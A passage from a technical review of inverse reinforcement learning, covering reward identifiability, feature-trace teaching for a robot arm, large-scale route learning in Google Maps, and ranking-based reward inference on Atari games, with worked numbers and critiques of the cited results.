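Demonstrations also can't show how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes. For the road that the police close one morning in twenty, adding 1 to the reward for getting through and subtracting 19 from the reward for having to turn back changes the average by 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, so the commuter behaves as before. If the police start closing the road every second morning, the altered reward for taking it is too low by 9 on average. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, a reward that fitted perfectly in the old environment can have any average value in the new one.

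Limiting the reward's inputs to the state and action removes this last freedom, but then the shaping terms no longer cancel on a new map. A stricter limit allows only the current state as input. Cao and colleagues show that with deterministic transitions, such a reward is determined up to a constant exactly when all the states are linked. Two states are linked if different actions in the same state lead to them, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. AIRL's guarantee relies on a similar condition, but Cao and colleagues found the original statement of that condition imprecise about the role of actions and, on some readings, insufficient. The true reward must also depend only on the state, and training cannot ensure this.

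Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity doesn't matter if the goal is only an optimal policy for the environment in which the demonstrator was recorded. They also caution that their results assume unlimited data and a demonstrator who behaves exactly as the model assumes. Real people don't behave that way, so the problem is worse in practice.

### What a second environment or discount factor adds

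Cao and colleagues also proved that policies from two environments are usually enough to determine the reward up to a constant. The demonstrators must have the same reward, and the environments must differ enough in their discount factors or transitions.

Suppose a second commuter has the same reward but is very impatient, with a discount factor of 0.1. The river route's advantage is then 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.52, so this commuter takes it on 62.7% of mornings, compared with 66.4% for the first. The two commuters' log odds differ by 0.68 − 0.52 = 0.16, and their discount factors differ by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The second-half advantage must therefore be 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2, and the first-half advantage 0.68 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.5.

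The calculation uses exact percentages, but percentages estimated from real recordings are noisy. Each commuter would have to provide about 1,400 mornings before the difference of 0.16 was twice its standard error. Cao and colleagues warn that the two environments must give a well-conditioned system of equations, or small errors in the estimated policies will cause large errors in the reward. In their numerical example, the discount factors were far apart, at 0.95 and 0.25, and adding the second policy reduced the errors by an order of magnitude and recovered the reward up to a constant.

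In the proof, subtracting one demonstrator's reward formula from the other's gives an equation for each state and action, with the two value functions as unknowns. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the exception in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one function in the first environment has the same effect as shaping it with another function in the second.

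A deadline can replace the second environment. If the reward doesn't change over time and the algorithm is given the reward at the end, changes in behaviour as the deadline approaches can separate immediate from later rewards. Cao and colleagues give conditions on the map under which this works.

An impatient commuter would not help separate the view from the smooth surface, however, because both features would still occur together. To separate them, the second environment has to contain a road with only one of them. The theorems avoid this problem by assuming a finite list of states that the demonstrator visits repeatedly, an assumption that camera images don't meet.

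### Accidental cues in large observations

Suppose the commuter took the river road on five of ten recorded mornings and the hill road on the other five. The recordings also contain irrelevant yes-or-no cues, such as whether a van was parked along the way, and each cue is a fair coin toss. The probability that a given cue perfectly separates the river mornings from the hill mornings is 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512. With ten cues, the chance that at least one does so is 2%. With 28,224 cues, the number of values in the Atari input, the expected number of such cues is 55.

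Independent recordings eliminate such coincidences quickly. After 16 mornings, the expected number of perfect cues is below one. But a network can also combine cues, and there are 398 million pairs. Whether the two cues in a pair agree is another coin toss, so it takes 30 mornings to bring the expected number of perfect pairs below one. A network flexible enough to use any combination of cues will find one that fits, however many mornings are recorded.

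Further recordings don't separate cues that have a common cause. The river is visible on every drive along the river road, so it always appears with the smooth surface. The number of pixels showing each cue also affects how much of the reward it receives. If 99 pixels show the water, one shows the surface, and all of them change by the same amount between the two roads, a linear reward trained from zero will attribute 99% of the river road's advantage to the water, with or without a penalty on squared weights. Entropy maximisation doesn't change this split.

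### A robot arm with 27 inputs

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) measured how well a learned reward generalises to states far from the demonstrations. A seven-jointed robot arm carried a cup near a laptop and a person. The input was the three-dimensional coordinates of the seven joints and two objects, 27 numbers in total.

The true reward gave equal weight to two features and zero weight to a third, which measured whether the cup was upright. The robot already had the cup feature and one of the two weighted features, and had to learn the other. Across the three tasks, the missing feature was horizontal distance from the laptop, distance from the table, or distance from the person, with more space required in front of the person than at the side.

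The baseline was a deep version of maximum-entropy IRL. A network with two layers of 128 units reduced the 27 numbers to one, and a final layer combined that number with the known features. An expert gave the demonstrations on the physical robot, with varied starting points and goals to make them informative. The baseline received up to ten demonstrations, averaging 61 states each, while the alternative method received up to ten recordings of another kind, averaging 39 states each, so the baseline had more data.

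Bobu and colleagues compared each learned reward with the true one at 10,000 states sampled from everywhere the arm could reach, using ten random seeds. The baseline's error was higher for every amount of data and did not fall steadily with more demonstrations. It also varied widely between seeds, which the researchers took as a sign that the result depended heavily on which demonstrations the network saw and that it was probably overfitting. When they planned 100 trajectories with each reward, the baseline's trajectories scored worse under the true reward, so its errors led to worse behavior, which harmless reward shaping would not do.

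The experiment doesn't show whether the baseline had too few demonstrations or whether the demonstrations were ambiguous in a way that more of them wouldn't resolve. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline's weakness might disappear with more data, though collecting it would burden the person teaching the robot. The baseline was also only an approximation to maximum-entropy IRL. It estimated the learner's behaviour from one optimised trajectory for each starting point and goal, which leaves out the randomness that the theory requires.

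A follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), gave the baseline no known features and up to 30 demonstrations. When the true reward depended only on distance from the table, the baseline eventually learned it well. When the reward combined two or three features, it found roughly where the laptop and the person were but got the trade-offs wrong. The baseline could therefore learn a simple reward, but it had more difficulty as the reward became more complex.

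### Teaching one feature at a time

The alternative method asks people to teach the missing feature directly. A person moves the arm from a state where the feature is high to one where it is low, for example from above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. Bobu and colleagues call the recording a *feature trace*. The feature should fall along the whole trace, so every pair of states in it provides a comparison. If φ is the feature network, the model gives state s a higher value than state s′ with probability

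exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

and training maximises the probability of the comparisons. A trace of 39 states contains 741 pairs, so ten traces provide about 7,400 comparisons. Training also encourages all traces to start at the same value and end at the same value.

The robot asks for traces when someone pushes its arm and the features it knows can't explain the push. After learning the new feature, it uses the push to set the feature's weight. It changes the weight in proportion to the difference between the feature's total along the corrected trajectory and its total along the planned one. This update is the feature-matching gradient with a single correction in place of the demonstrations.

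The reward error of this method fell consistently with more traces. The researchers suggest this is partly because a demonstration has to teach both which features matter and how to trade them off, whereas a trace isolates one feature. Traces also cover bad states that a good demonstration avoids, such as the cup directly above the laptop. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of teaching that provide different information, since the person giving traces has already worked out what the robot is missing.

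Even feature networks pick up irrelevant cues, which Bobu and colleagues measured by changing the inputs. One feature penalised moving the cup over or between two objects. Given 27 inputs, the network learned the feature's general shape but missed the fine detail, which it captured when given only the nine coordinates of the gripper and the two objects. Conversely, adding nine numbers for the gripper's orientation made two of the six features they tested noticeably worse.

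The full description of the arm and objects had 97 numbers, all of which can be calculated from seven joint angles and six object coordinates. The additional 84 numbers added no information about the state, but they gave the network more ways to fit the traces by accident. Joint positions worked better than the more compact joint angles, however, so fewer inputs were not always better. A rule that chose between position and orientation inputs by testing each on held-out traces was correct about 85% of the time.

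Twelve novices then taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to random ones. When one feature was missing from the reward, the novices' features led to better rewards than the baseline, which learned from expert demonstrations on the physical robot. But in the follow-up, where the robot had to build the whole reward from novice-taught features, Bobu and colleagues found no reliable advantage over the baseline. They suspect that dragging a three-dimensional arm with a mouse made the traces noisy.

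All twelve participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Someone who wants the robot to make people comfortable may not know how to demonstrate comfort in a trace. The method is also untested on images, where Bobu and colleagues expect accidental correlations to be a problem. They suggest compressing the images first or using methods that look for causal relationships.

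### Averaging, simplicity and imperfect demonstrators

Without further information, an algorithm still has to choose one reward from those that fit the demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes averaging these rewards. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so the policy that is optimal for the average reward, or *centroid*, has the smallest average loss over the set.

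The set of fitting rewards is infinitely large, so the average depends on how the researcher limits the set. A simple limit on the size of the reward favours some demonstrator policies over others. Lazzati and Metelli instead limit the size of the values and advantages that a reward can produce, and prove that this limit doesn't favour any policy. For the maximum-entropy model, their average, called the centroid, is ln π(a|s) up to scale. This follows from the formula for the fitting rewards, because v is as likely to be positive as negative and its terms average to zero.

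The resulting reward merely restates the commuter's habits. In the researchers' simulations on 10 by 10 grids, the new environment reversed the direction of every movement action. The learned policies tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the same states, even though those actions now led the opposite way. This may be a reasonable response to complete ignorance, but it gives up on finding out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

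Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the true reward is simple. They study rewards that can change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because every time step has its own free values. One of their methods provably finds a reward with the fewest changes by working backwards from the last step and keeping the reward constant for as long as it stays consistent with the policy. The other searches for rewards built from as few features as possible, without knowing the features in advance. This problem is hard, so they solve a convex approximation instead.

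They tested the second method by learning a reward on an open 5 by 5 grid and using it on two altered grids. The table gives the log-likelihood of trajectories from an optimal policy for the true reward, so values closer to zero are better.

| Policy used on the altered grid | Grid with walls | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the few-features reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
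| Copied unchanged from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Optimal for the maximum-entropy IRL reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The maximum-entropy reward transferred worse than copying the old policy. The method received the true features, but it was at a disadvantage because its reward had to stay constant while the true reward changed. All the methods learned from the demonstrator's exact policy. When the fewest-changes method learned from recorded trajectories instead, it needed eight million of them to find all five changes in a reward on the same small grid, and with 200,000 it found about one. A simplicity assumption can determine which reward to choose, but the algorithm still needs a very accurate estimate of the policy.

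Imperfect demonstrators can help because they visit states that a perfect one avoids. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) limit how far each demonstrator's return can fall below the best possible, and keep only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges this set. If the demonstrators are varied enough, the set can shrink to rewards under which the truly optimal behaviour is at least nearly optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to that behaviour. Maximum-entropy IRL tends to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, and Kim and colleagues construct cases where its error stays fixed while their method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

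The guarantees depend on the limits being correct. If someone labels a clumsy driver as nearly perfect, the algorithm may discard the true reward. It also never rules out a constant reward, so the method still needs another rule for choosing among the remaining rewards. Kim and colleagues report that the method outperformed the baselines on a grid and in fine-tuning a large language model.

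## More demonstrations, or features learned from other data

Teaching a robot by guiding its arm takes someone's time, but people produce driving demonstrations during their ordinary trips. Driving is therefore a good test of whether plentiful data stops a deep reward network from overfitting. When demonstrations are scarce, an engineer can learn the features from other data and use the demonstrations only to set a few weights.

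### A golf cart in Milton Keynes

For *Watch This*, 13 people drove a modified electric golf cart around the footpaths and cycle lanes of Milton Keynes, England, over a year. The researchers cut more than 120 km of driving into over 25,000 trajectories, each about 15 m long. Two laser scanners measured the surroundings, and the researchers projected the measurements onto a 25 by 25 metre grid of cells 25 cm wide. Each cell had three numbers: the mean and variance of the heights of the laser points in it, and whether any scan had reached it. The input therefore had 100 × 100 × 3 = 30,000 numbers, slightly more than the Atari input.

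The planning problem was much smaller because the states were the 10,000 cells and the researchers simplified the cart's movements to a few steps between cells. The backward and forward passes could therefore visit every cell. A convolutional network turned the laser map into a reward for each cell.

The researchers compared three networks with the hand-made cost map that their vehicles already used. That map treats a cell as an obstacle if the heights in it vary a lot, treats unseen cells as impassable, and widens every obstacle by the size of the cart. One network used pooling, which summarises neighbouring cells, making the network less sensitive to small shifts but losing exact positions. The multi-scale network ran a pooled branch alongside an unpooled one. Lower numbers are better in every column.

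| Cost map | Minus log probability of the driven path | Distance of predicted paths from the driven path | Driven paths rejected as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 78.13 | 0.284 | 44.1% |
| Standard network | 69.35 | 0.221 | 47.1% |
| Pooling network | 69.73 | 0.230 | 100% |
| Multi-scale network | 65.39 | 0.200 | 20.6% |

All three networks predicted the drivers better than the hand-made map did, which is unsurprising because training maximises the probability of driven paths. The last column shows a harder test, in which the researchers set each network's threshold to reject all of a set of invented collision paths, then counted how many real paths it also rejected. Only the multi-scale network beat the hand-made map on this test.

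The learned map was also less affected by a miscalibrated sensor. Tilting one scanner by as little as one degree can create phantom obstacles in front of the cart. With miscalibrated data, the hand-made map rejected 97.1% of the driven paths, while the multi-scale network rejected 52.5%. The network could learn from the demonstrations that people drive over the phantom obstacles.

These results are weak evidence of how well the network would perform in another town. The 25,000 trajectories of 15 m total 375 km, about three times the distance driven, so they overlap. The researchers randomly assigned 95% of them to training and 5% to testing, so many test paths probably cover some of the same ground as training paths.

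### Starting from a hand-made cost map

Even 25,000 demonstrations leave most of a map without useful feedback, because the error signal is zero in any cell that neither the demonstrator nor the learner visits. In *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) addressed this by first training the network to reproduce cost maps that a hand-written program generated from the laser data. These maps need no human labelling and provide a target for every cell. They then refined the network on the demonstrations using maximum-entropy IRL.

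On a version of the same data with shorter trajectories, pretraining reduced the negative log probability of the driven paths from 47.5 to 46.8, compared with 56.4 for the hand-made map. The distance from the driven paths fell from 0.218 to 0.182. Pretraining also made the network less likely to accept a collision path. In Wulfmeier and colleagues' examples, the refined network treated slopes as passable and stairs as obstacles. The hand-made rule can get both wrong because it uses only the range of heights within a cell.

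Every learned map showed false obstacles starting about 13 m from the cart, which was the length of the demonstrations. The demonstrator never goes beyond that distance, but the learner's planner sometimes does, so training keeps lowering the reward of the cells there. Adding more demonstrations of the same length would not fix this.

### 110 million routes on Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) used far more data. Their road network had 200 million states, one per road segment. They trained on 110 million routes recorded over two weeks from people using the app's navigation, and validated on 10 million routes from other dates. The baseline picks the route with the lowest predicted travel time after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

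The final system predicted the entire driven route correctly for 49.6% of car journeys worldwide, compared with 42.8% for the baseline, a relative improvement of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters, which the researchers tested only in selected cities, the improvement was about 24%.

Very little of this came from using a neural network. The table shows results for maximum-entropy IRL with different rewards in nine metropolitan areas.

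| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Car routes correct | Moped and scooter routes correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | n/a | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Linear | 3,900 | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 45.4% | 49.6% |
| One weight per road segment | 360 million | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| Neural network plus one weight per segment | 360 million | 50.1% | 54.9% |

For cars, replacing the linear reward with a network added 0.2 percentage points, while giving each road segment its own weight added 4.0. These weights work like the indicator features that caused overfitting in small samples, but here there are 110 million routes. A car route has about 100 segments, so the routes would visit each segment about 50 times if they were spread evenly. A penalty on the weights' absolute values also tends to keep a segment's weight at zero when there isn't good evidence for it.

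The segment weights can correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a useful road as private because it had a gate that is never closed. The algorithm gave that segment a large positive weight, which cancelled the penalty for private roads. But each weight applies to only one segment, so it can't help on a road that nobody has driven.

Segment weights alone also gave poor probabilities. The average negative log probability of the real car route was 26.7, compared with 4.4 for the linear reward. Adding the neural network reduced it to 2.9. A reward can therefore pick the best route well even when it predicts the whole distribution poorly.

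### Training on a road map with loops

Maximum-entropy IRL was sometimes unstable on the road network. Without a discount factor, the partition function includes routes that repeat loops any number of times. Suppose every junction offers two onward roads and every segment has a reward of −r. Each additional segment doubles the number of routes and multiplies the weight of each by exp(−r), so the sum is finite only if 2 exp(−r) is below 1, or r is above about 0.69. Barnes and colleagues proved a general version of this condition. In their experiments, the training loss tended to jump when rewards came close to zero, but they could control this by choosing starting values and learning rates carefully.

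Their final system used a hybrid method called receding horizon inverse planning. The learner chooses the next H segments with maximum-entropy probabilities, then follows the single best route to the destination. An infinite H gives ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. With H set to 10, the method produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the ordinary version. It was only about 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the next-best IRL method for either kind of vehicle. The researchers call these gains statistically significant, but the p-values were 0.051 and 0.122, both above the usual 0.05 threshold.

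The hybrid also weakens the link to feature matching. At each point on a driven route, its gradient compares what happens if the learner takes the driver's next turn and then follows its own policy with what happens if it follows its own policy immediately. With an infinite H, these comparisons add up along the route to exactly the demonstrator's feature counts minus the learner's. With H at 10, the other terms don't cancel, so the most accurate system isn't trained to match the feature counts exactly.

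Even this many routes may not show what drivers prefer, because the drivers were using the app's navigation and may sometimes have chosen a route because it was suggested. Barnes and colleagues tried to filter the data, but they acknowledge that the system will still learn some rewards that don't reflect people's true preferences.

In the golf cart and Google Maps projects, the algorithm could list every grid cell or road segment and where each move would lead. It therefore avoided the hardest part of learning from images, because it didn't have to predict the next camera image or estimate the partition function from random samples. On Google Maps, the inputs were also ready-made features, such as travel time, distance, speed limit and road surface. These projects show that IRL can benefit from huge numbers of demonstrations when a map is already available.

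### A small reward layer on frozen features

If the feature extractor is trained on other data and then frozen, the sampling bound for fixed features applies again. For 64 outputs between 0 and 1, the bound gives 393 demonstrations to estimate every feature count to within a tenth of its maximum, compared with about 555 million for a network with a million adjustable 16-bit parameters.

The disadvantage is that no number of demonstrations can restore a detail that the extractor has dropped. Suppose two images produce the same 64 numbers, but their true rewards are 0.6 and 0.4. Any reward computed from those numbers is the same for both images, so it is off by at least 0.1 for one of them. With a discount factor of 0.9, errors of 0.1 at every step can reduce the learner's return by up to 2 points out of a maximum of 10. The video-game autoencoder that erased the ball in Pong could cause such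 errors.

An extractor can also preserve a detail in a form the final layer can't use, for example by giving the positions of Pong's ball and paddle but not the distance between them.

The master's thesis *On the Scalability of Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning in High-Dimensional State Spaces* (Maathuis, 2020) combined adversarial IRL with three kinds of autoencoder, using 20 demonstrations per game. On Catcher, raw pixels worked best. On Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road, an autoencoder with discrete codes led to a score of about 21, while raw pixels never got past 9. But the player had only learned to move forward as fast as possible and didn't avoid the cars, so the higher score is weak evidence of a better reward. On Pong, nothing worked, even though the discrete autoencoder reproduced the frames almost perfectly and kept the ball visible.

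### Ranking twelve demonstrations

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, used frozen features with an additional source of information, a ranking of the demonstrations from worst to best. Their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation, trains a network to compress four Atari frames into 64 features and then freezes it. The reward is a weighted sum of these features. If Φᵢ and Φⱼ are the feature totals of two demonstrations, the model gives the second a higher rank with probability

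exp(w·Φⱼ) / (exp(w·Φᵢ) + exp(w·Φⱼ))

In maximum-entropy IRL, the denominator is a sum over all possible trajectories. Here the sum has only two terms, so the algorithm doesn't need to plan, sample trajectories or know the transitions. It calculates each demonstration's feature totals once and then tests many weight vectors against the ranking. This let it generate 100,000 plausible rewards in about five minutes on a laptop. According to Brown and colleagues, standard Bayesian IRL would need more than ten hours on a graphics processor to generate one.

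The method uses feature counts to find weights that rank the demonstrations correctly, rather than matching the counts, so the resulting policy can outperform every demonstration. On small grids with four known features, its average loss was 0.019 with ten random trajectories ranked by their true reward, about the same as the 0.020 for Bayesian IRL with ten optimal demonstrations. With two trajectories, which provide a single comparison, its loss was 1.779, compared with 0.044 for Bayesian IRL.

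For the Atari tests, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations from partly trained programs and ranked them by the true score. They trained the features on prediction tasks alone, on the ranking alone, or on both. The prediction tasks included reconstructing the frame, predicting what happens next, and estimating the time between two frames. In all three cases, they then used the ranking to set the final weights. For each version of the features, the table gives the average score of the better of two policies, one trained on the average reward and the other on the most probable reward.

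| Game | Best demonstration | GAIL | Prediction tasks only | Ranking only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 356 | 180 | 4,276 | 5,870 |
| Breakout | 32 | 0.3 | 367 | 410 | 393 |
| Enduro | 84 | 0.3 | 0 | 479 | 488 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 0 | 683 | 675 | 735 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 370 | 396 | 1,482 | 1,119 |

With both kinds of training, the policies beat the best demonstration in every game. GAIL, which had no rankings, learned from ten demonstrations about as good as the best of the 12, but it did badly even at imitating them. The prediction tasks alone were enough for Breakout and Seaquest but failed on the other three games. The final layer had the same ranking each time, so the difference must come from the features. Even if features can be used to reconstruct a frame or predict the next one, a weighted sum of them may not be able to express the reward.

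The sampling bound doesn't strictly apply to these experiments, because the features and weights were learned from the same 12 demonstrations. The rankings also contained no mistakes, but a person's rankings might.

Using many plausible rewards instead of one can reveal some errors. In Beam Rider, a player that does nothing can survive for almost 100,000 steps without scoring a point. Its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained players. But the predictions varied widely between rewards, with 5% of them giving a return below −1,557. This check failed in Seaquest. The idle player's average predicted return was 2,472, and only 5% of the rewards gave it less than 842, while no partly trained player's average exceeded 56. Adding one recording of an idle player to the original 12 demonstrations, ranked below the others, corrected the error and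 reduced the idle player's average to −322.

### Borrowing demonstrations from related tasks

Demonstrations of other tasks can also help if their rewards have something in common with the new one. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a separate list of weights θᵢ for each task but pull each list towards the average θ̄. The gradient for task i becomes

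demonstrator's counts − learner's counts − λ(θᵢ − θ̄)

where λ controls the strength of the pull. At the solution, the counts in each task differ by λ(θᵢ − θ̄). With λ = 0.1, for instance, a weight that is 0.5 above the average leaves a mismatch of 0.05. This is still feature matching, but with a tolerance that depends on how unusual the weight is.

They tested it on a 9 by 9 grid containing dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One demonstrator liked silver, another liked gold, and a third liked both. The algorithm had no information about what was in each cell, so it had to learn a separate reward for every one. Given 1,000 demonstrations from each of two demonstrators, it found a nearly optimal policy for the remaining one from two demonstrations in all five runs. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL needed at least 50 demonstrations in its best run. Pooling all the demonstrations as if they came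 from one demonstrator failed for those who liked only gold or only silver.

The same penalty is less suitable for neural networks, because the reward can be very sensitive to some parameters and almost unaffected by large changes in others. Gleave and Habryka therefore tried *meta-learning*, which trains the network's starting parameters so that it can adapt quickly to a new task. They combined this with adversarial IRL on simulated robots, but the results were poor. Adversarial IRL did badly even on single tasks with ample data, apparently because the tasks had several optimal ways to behave.

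Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had more success by combining meta-learning with maximum-entropy IRL on problems whose states the algorithm could list. During training, the algorithm takes a gradient step on a few demonstrations of one task, then computes the probability of other demonstrations of that task under the new reward. It adjusts the starting parameters to raise this probability, and repeats the process across many tasks. Because the gradient step did not use these other demonstrations, this training penalises starting parameters that lead to memorisation.

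In one test, an agent crossed a map seen from above to reach a target object while avoiding two others and preferring some types of ground. Each method learned the reward on one map and was evaluated by expected value difference on another map with the same objects in different places. The alternative methods overfitted until they had at least ten demonstrations, but the meta-learned network did well with fewer. With 20 or more, a network trained from scratch did as well as the meta-learned one.

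A harder test used simulated houses, where the agent had to go to an object or a room, or pick up an object and take it somewhere else. For each view, the reward network received a 32 by 24 grid with 61 channels, one per type of object, making 46,848 numbers in all. The simulator labelled the objects, so the network didn't have to recognise them from a photograph. The table shows success rates for new tasks in familiar houses, with five demonstrations each.

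| Method | Go to an object or room | Pick up and deliver an object |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 8.2% | 0.4% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL after ordinary pretraining | 83.7% | 37.3% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL from scratch | 87.9% | 42.4% |
| Meta-learned maximum-entropy IRL | 90.7% | 52.3% |

Ordinary pretraining, which follows the average gradient across all tasks, did worse than no pretraining. It fits one reward to all tasks, which may be a poor starting point for any particular one. Meta-learning helped most on the harder task, and the methods ranked in the same order in unfamiliar houses.

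Xu and colleagues report overall success rates of 77.3% for meta-learning, 65.4% for training from scratch and 60.8% for ordinary pretraining. The meta-learning figure looks too high, because the other two are close to a simple average of the results for the two kinds of task. The same average for meta-learning would be about 72%, which would still make it the best method.

Training from scratch did well partly because the algorithm had more than the five demonstrations to learn from. It used every view in the house, about 2,258 on average, to compute the learner's visits. A robot in a real house would not have all these images in advance, or a table of which view each action leads to. Meta-learning doesn't reduce the total amount of demonstration data, since it first needed demonstrations of 1,004 other tasks.

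### Pretrained vision and language models

A large model trained on general images or text could provide features without demonstrations of related tasks. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) uses vision foundation models (general-purpose image networks) to predict dense rewards, which score each step instead of only the final result. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) uses a vision-language model as the reward and adjusts its prompt. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) treats reward inference as supervised learning.

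Adjusting a prompt departs from feature matching because a prompt is not a list of weights on fixed features. A learner with the same feature counts as the demonstrator therefore isn't guaranteed the same return under every reward a prompt could produce. Supervised learning also doesn't require feature matching, because it fits a predictor to target values instead of comparing the learner's visits with the demonstrator's.

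To keep feature matching, an engineer could freeze a pretrained image network, average its outputs over the demonstrations and fit one weight to each output with maximum-entropy IRL. The algorithm would still have to estimate the learner's averages by running policies. The best test of the features would be to change the image network while keeping the demonstrations and planning method the same, then train a new policy on each learned reward in a different environment. Even with good features, the algorithm could not determine which of two cues the demonstrator cared about if the cues always occurred together in the demonstrations.
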